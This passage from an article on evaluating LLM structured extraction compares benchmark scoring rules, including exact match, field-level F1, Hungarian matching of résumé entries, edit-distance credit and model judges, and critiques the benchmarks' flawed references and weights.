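| Images of documents | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio of meetings | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

The models received transcripts instead of the images and audio, so their own vision and speech recognition can't explain the differences. Stronger models have come out since, and the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the absolute scores. On text passages, GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON more than 99.9% of the time, but fewer than half of its records were entirely correct.

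The scoring rule is so strict that some of the "wrong" values are probably acceptable. One published example asks whether two film directors have the same nationality. The record has two names, two nationalities, a yes-or-no answer and a field called "reasoning". A model that gets everything right but words its reasoning differently scores 5/6, or 0.83. The rule also compares lists by position, and nearly all the meeting records have lists of objects or deep nesting. The 23.7% therefore combines real errors with differences in wording and order.

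Singh and colleagues also report a more lenient score based on shared words. On text passages, GPT-5 ranked fourth by that score and thirteenth by exact match. Either it gave correct answers in slightly different words or it made many small errors, and someone would have to read the outputs to find out which.

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, scored field names and values separately. They tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 synthetic emails, such as sick-leave requests and equipment loans, and combined the two scores as

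$$F_1 = 0.25 \cdot F_{1,\text{names}} + 0.75 \cdot F_{1,\text{values}}$$

Values get more weight because a wrong value can silently corrupt the data that other programs use. GPT-4o's combined F1 was 0.96, and it left out no field names. If its score for names was 1, its score for values was (0.96 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.95.

The combined F1 does not distinguish well between models. Phi-3.5, a small model, scored 0.95 even though it produced almost no perfect records. The prompt used for this comparison made the small Phi-3 models return unusable JSON unusually often, so the F1 probably excludes those outputs.

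Any field score should therefore appear beside the share of records that are entirely correct. Two other benchmarks report both. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, tested five models on four datasets, one of which requires extracting personal details in 56 categories. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepJSONEval*, tested twelve models on deeply nested records.

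| Benchmark | Model | Field-level score | Wholly correct records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and Mueller, personal details | GPT-5 | 97.9% | 46% |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96% | 52% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 57.9% |
| Singh and colleagues, text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 52.6% |

The field-level scores follow different rules, so only differences within a row are very meaningful. The 97.9% for personal details may be inflated for another reason. Most texts contain only a few of the 56 categories. If the program counts fields correctly left empty as successes, a model that returns nothing for a text with five categories gets 51 of 56 fields right, or 91%, even though its recall is 0.

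### Résumé parsers scored by field

A résumé contains lists of jobs and degrees, and a parser may return them in a different order, miss one or invent one. Zhu and colleagues solve this with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two lists. They first compute how similar each reference job is to each returned job, using key fields such as the company and position. Suppose the similarities are:

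| | Returned job 1 | Returned job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference job 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reference job 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A program that took the highest similarity first would pair the two first jobs, leaving the other two with a similarity of 0.1, for a total of 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the crossed pairing, which totals 1.5. The scoring program then compares the dates, titles and descriptions within each pair, and a field counts as correct only if its job has a partner and the values match.

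These are the F1 scores for three types of field. The first two rows are for Claude-4 reading the output of text-recognition software. The last two are for models inside the team's own system, which also identifies the page layout.

| System | Résumés | Dates | Employers, schools, titles etc. | Long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4 with text recognition | 494 synthetic | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.684 |
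| Claude-4 with text recognition | 100 real | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.548 |
| Claude-4 in the team's system | 100 real | 0.972 | 0.949 | 0.854 |
| Fine-tuned small model in the team's system | 100 real | 0.984 | 0.937 | 0.846 |

A developer can see from the table what to fix. Claude-4 was already excellent at dates but often failed to copy job descriptions accurately. In the team's system, the model returns only the line numbers of a description, and a program copies those lines from the résumé. Long-text F1 on the real résumés rose from 0.548 to 0.854, while the score for dates fell slightly.

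The overall averages for the real résumés are less reliable. For Claude-4 with text recognition, Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.896, a recall of 0.901 and an F1 of 0.919. F1 can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, either for one field or averaged over many, so these three figures can't all describe the same fields. The claim that the fine-tuned small model beats Claude-4 (0.964 against 0.959) comes from the same set of averages. In the table above, the small model leads only on dates, and an appendix gives it a lower score there too.

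Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *JobMatchAI*, show why precision needs recall beside it. They built a job-search system and compared its résumé parser with a simpler one on 45 labelled résumés:

| Skills | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple parser | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| JobMatchAI's parser | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The skills the new parser extracts are almost always correct, but it misses 88% of those listed. The team chose to keep only the top-ranked skill from each résumé because they feared that false skills would produce bad search results. Since that one skill is about 12% of those listed, the average résumé probably listed about eight.

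Vyas and colleagues then tested that assumption by letting the parser return three skills and their synonyms, which changed precision to about 0.65 and recall to about 0.50. The system's job-ranking score rose from 0.791 to 0.817. They concluded that low recall had done more harm than low precision would. The conclusion is tentative because the increase is small compared with their confidence intervals, typically about 0.20 wide. A company that automatically rejects applicants for lacking a skill would have even more reason to want high recall, while one that uses the record to verify qualifications needs high precision.

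### Correct values that the comparison rejects

Normalisation fixes most differences in date format, with a few exceptions. "03/04/2021" means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, and a program can't determine which date is meant without information about where the résumé came from. If the reference has "2021" and the parser returns "2021-03", the evaluator has to decide whether the extra month is an error, preferably by checking the résumé.

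Names have no standard format to convert them to. "M. Gomez" is probably Maria Gomez, but a database may treat them as two people. "IBM" and "International Business Machines" refer to the same employer, and "USA" and "United States" to the same country, but a scorer can match them only with a list of known aliases.

Comparing list items by position can turn one small error into several. If the reference is Python, SQL, Java and the parser returns SQL, Java, no item is in its expected place and the score is 0 out of 3. Compared as sets, the same output has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Singh and colleagues compare by position because the order of receipt lines or speaker turns is part of the answer, but they acknowledge that their rule also penalises harmless reordering.

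*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) lets the evaluator state in the schema whether each list is ordered. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to match items in unordered lists, such as skills, and an alignment that preserves order for ordered lists.

Even optimal pairing can go wrong. If an applicant held the same job title twice at the same company, and the program compares only titles and companies, both possible pairings score equally well. Choosing the wrong one turns four correct dates into four errors. The algorithm will also pair a job the parser missed with one it invented if those are the only two left. If both have "present" as their end date, that field counts as correct. According to Drchal, Stickler, a scoring library from Amazon's cloud division, avoids this by treating pairs below a similarity threshold as false detections.

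### Wrong references and arbitrary weights

Goh and Mueller found that many apparent model errors were mistakes in the benchmarks' reference records. They ran several public datasets through error-detection software sold by their company, Cleanlab, and report that every one was full of wrong or inconsistent labels. In a dataset of financial news, annotators had extracted a type of information from some texts but not from equivalent ones. Because Goh and Mueller give no error rates and their company sells the software, their examples are better evidence than their claim about every dataset. They corrected two of the datasets, and had to remove five categories from the financial one, including "Action" and "Sector", as too ambiguous or overlapping to score.

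Singh and colleagues estimate from samples that about 3% of the references for the text passages still had errors after people and a language model had checked them. The top five models on that source are within one percentage point of each other, so their order means little. The language model that helped check the references, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and it came first on the meetings. People wrote the references, which limits any advantage, but a reviewer that wasn't being tested would have been a better choice.

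A field-by-field score also depends on what counts as a field. The six models in Ferguson and colleagues' test passed 844 field checks. Their valid outputs covered about 1,870 schema fields, which gives a pass rate of 45%, but the published accuracy for valid outputs is 72.9%. The two figures must use different denominators, perhaps because one counts a list of jobs as a single field and the other counts every field inside it.

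Combining the scores into a single total also requires weights. Tenckhoff and colleagues weight F1 and the score for wholly correct records equally, based on early experiments and feedback from practitioners. With these weights, Phi-3.5 and the smallest Gemma 3 model tie at 0.49. Phi-3.5 leads 0.67 to 0.65 if the score for wholly correct records counts for 30%, but Gemma leads 0.34 to 0.31 if it counts for 70%. The team had tried weights throughout this range.

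No experiment can find the right weights for the fields, because the right weights depend on what the user cares about. A table with one row per field avoids the need to choose weights, and readers can apply their own.

### Do softer comparisons help?

One remedy is to give each type of value its own rule. Zhu and colleagues convert dates to year and month, accept partial matches for organisations and job titles, require descriptions to be more than 90% similar, and compare everything else exactly after removing capitals and punctuation. This is much better than one rule for all fields, but each rule lets some errors through:

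- Without punctuation, "maria.gomez@example.com" and "mariagomez@example.com" are identical, although they may be different people's addresses.
- If any shared part is enough, "engineer" matches "senior data engineer".
- In a description of 500 characters, changing "a team of 3" to "a team of 30" leaves the similarity far above 90%.

The team reports that its results consistently agreed with human judgment on a sample, but gives no figure.

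Another remedy is partial credit by edit distance. Tenckhoff and colleagues divide the number of edits by the length of the text to get a distance *l*. A string gets full credit if *l* is at most 0.1, and 0.5 × (1 − *l*) if it is higher. The table applies this formula, counting a replaced character as one edit and dividing by the longer string:

| Reference | Output | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 05.10.2023 | 05.10.2024 | 1.00 |
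| maria.gomez@example.com | maria.gomes@example.com | 1.00 |
| XY729B (an employee number) | XY729D | 0.42 |
| Maria Gomez | Maria Lopez | 0.41 |
| March 2021 | 2021-03 | 0.05 |

As with the Levenshtein ratio in the résumé studies, a wrong date can outscore a correct one in another format. This benchmark's schema fixes the date format, so correct dates in another format should be rare, but ten-character dates are common. Partial credit for wrong dates may partly explain why GPT-4o's F1 was 0.96 when only about half of its records were perfect. The formula also penalizes hopelessly wrong strings when *l* reaches 2. If *l* is a share of the longer string, it can't exceed 1, so the penalty never takes effect.

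Edit distance works for typing errors and text-recognition errors in long values, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a date, number or identifier is correct.

Language models can recognise equivalent values that no rule covers. *Evaluating Generative Language Models in Information Extraction as Subjective Question Correction* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SQC-Score, which uses two models. The first, a language model trained on marked exam answers, pairs each extracted fact with a reference fact that means the same. The second checks the unmatched facts against the source text and credits those the text supports. In one example, the reference lists China as Hong Kong's "country", while the output being scored calls the relation "place". The output also includes a politician's nationality, which is plausible but missing from the reference.

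To test the method, they showed people 800 outputs for each of three tasks, with the scores from several metrics, and asked which scores were most reasonable. People could choose more than one. The table shows how often they chose each metric, in percent:

| Metric | Detecting events | Extracting relations | Extracting details of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (similarity of embeddings) | 34 | 21 | 23 |
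| GPT-3.5 as a judge | 45 | 49 | 51 |
| F1 with exact comparison | 50 | 56 | 63 |
| SQC-Score (best version) | 57 | 61 | 67 |

People preferred SQC-Score to plain F1, but only by four to seven points. It changed the scores themselves far more, raising Llama 2's result on relation extraction from about 4 to 42. Exact comparison was surely too harsh there, but a modest preference for SQC-Score doesn't establish that 42 is accurate. When Fan and colleagues checked 200 of the extra facts that the second model had accepted, a fifth were wrong. With résumés, such errors could mean giving credit for invented skills.

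The second part is still a good idea, because it compares the output with the source as well as the reference. If a parser returns a skill that the reference lacks, someone can check the résumé and correct whichever record is wrong.

The GPT-3.5 judge did worse than plain F1 on all three tasks, but both the result and the model are old, and current models would probably do better. Ferguson and colleagues already use Gemini 2.5 Flash to match list items and to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Drchal objects that such judges are expensive, can give different verdicts on the same pair, favour certain positions and longer answers, and are hard to audit.

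Most of these problems shrink if the evaluator sends the judge only pairs that fail an exact comparison in fields where wording can vary. The evaluator can save each verdict, so that "JS" and "JavaScript" always get the same answer, and have people check a few hundred of them. Reporting how often these people agree with the judge in each field would give better evidence for résumés than any of these studies does.

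### Choosing a comparison for each field

The right comparison for a field depends on how many values would be acceptable. If there is only one, as with a phone number, the evaluator should convert the output and reference values to a common format and require an exact match. The more a correct answer can vary, the stronger the case for a less strict comparison.

| Field | Comparison | Report |
|---|---|---|
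| Phone, email, identifiers | Exact, after converting phone numbers to one format and ignoring capitals in email addresses | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Dates | Exact, after conversion to year and month | The same, with missing months counted separately |
| Applicant's name | Exact, ignoring capitals but keeping accents | The same, with a person checking the failures |
| Employers, schools, job titles | Exact or on a list of aliases, then a checked model judge | The same, with and without the judge |
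| Skills | As a set, with a list of synonyms | Precision and recall separately |
| Lists of jobs and degrees | Best pairing above a minimum similarity, then field by field | Missed and invented entries |
| Job descriptions | ROUGE-L or edit distance if the parser should copy, otherwise people or a checked judge | A separate column |

ROUGE is still reasonable for job descriptions and other long text that the parser is supposed to copy, because partial credit makes sense there. ROUGE-L's recall shows how much of the text the parser kept, and its precision shows how much the parser added. The evaluator should use a tokenizer that keeps accents and symbols, and shouldn't average the ROUGE score with the scores for dates and phone numbers.

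ROUGE will still miss the change from a team of 3 to a team of 30. A short program can catch many such errors by checking that every number in the extracted description also occurs in the original. If the parser returns line numbers, as in Zhu and colleagues' system, the evaluator can compare those and needs no text metric.
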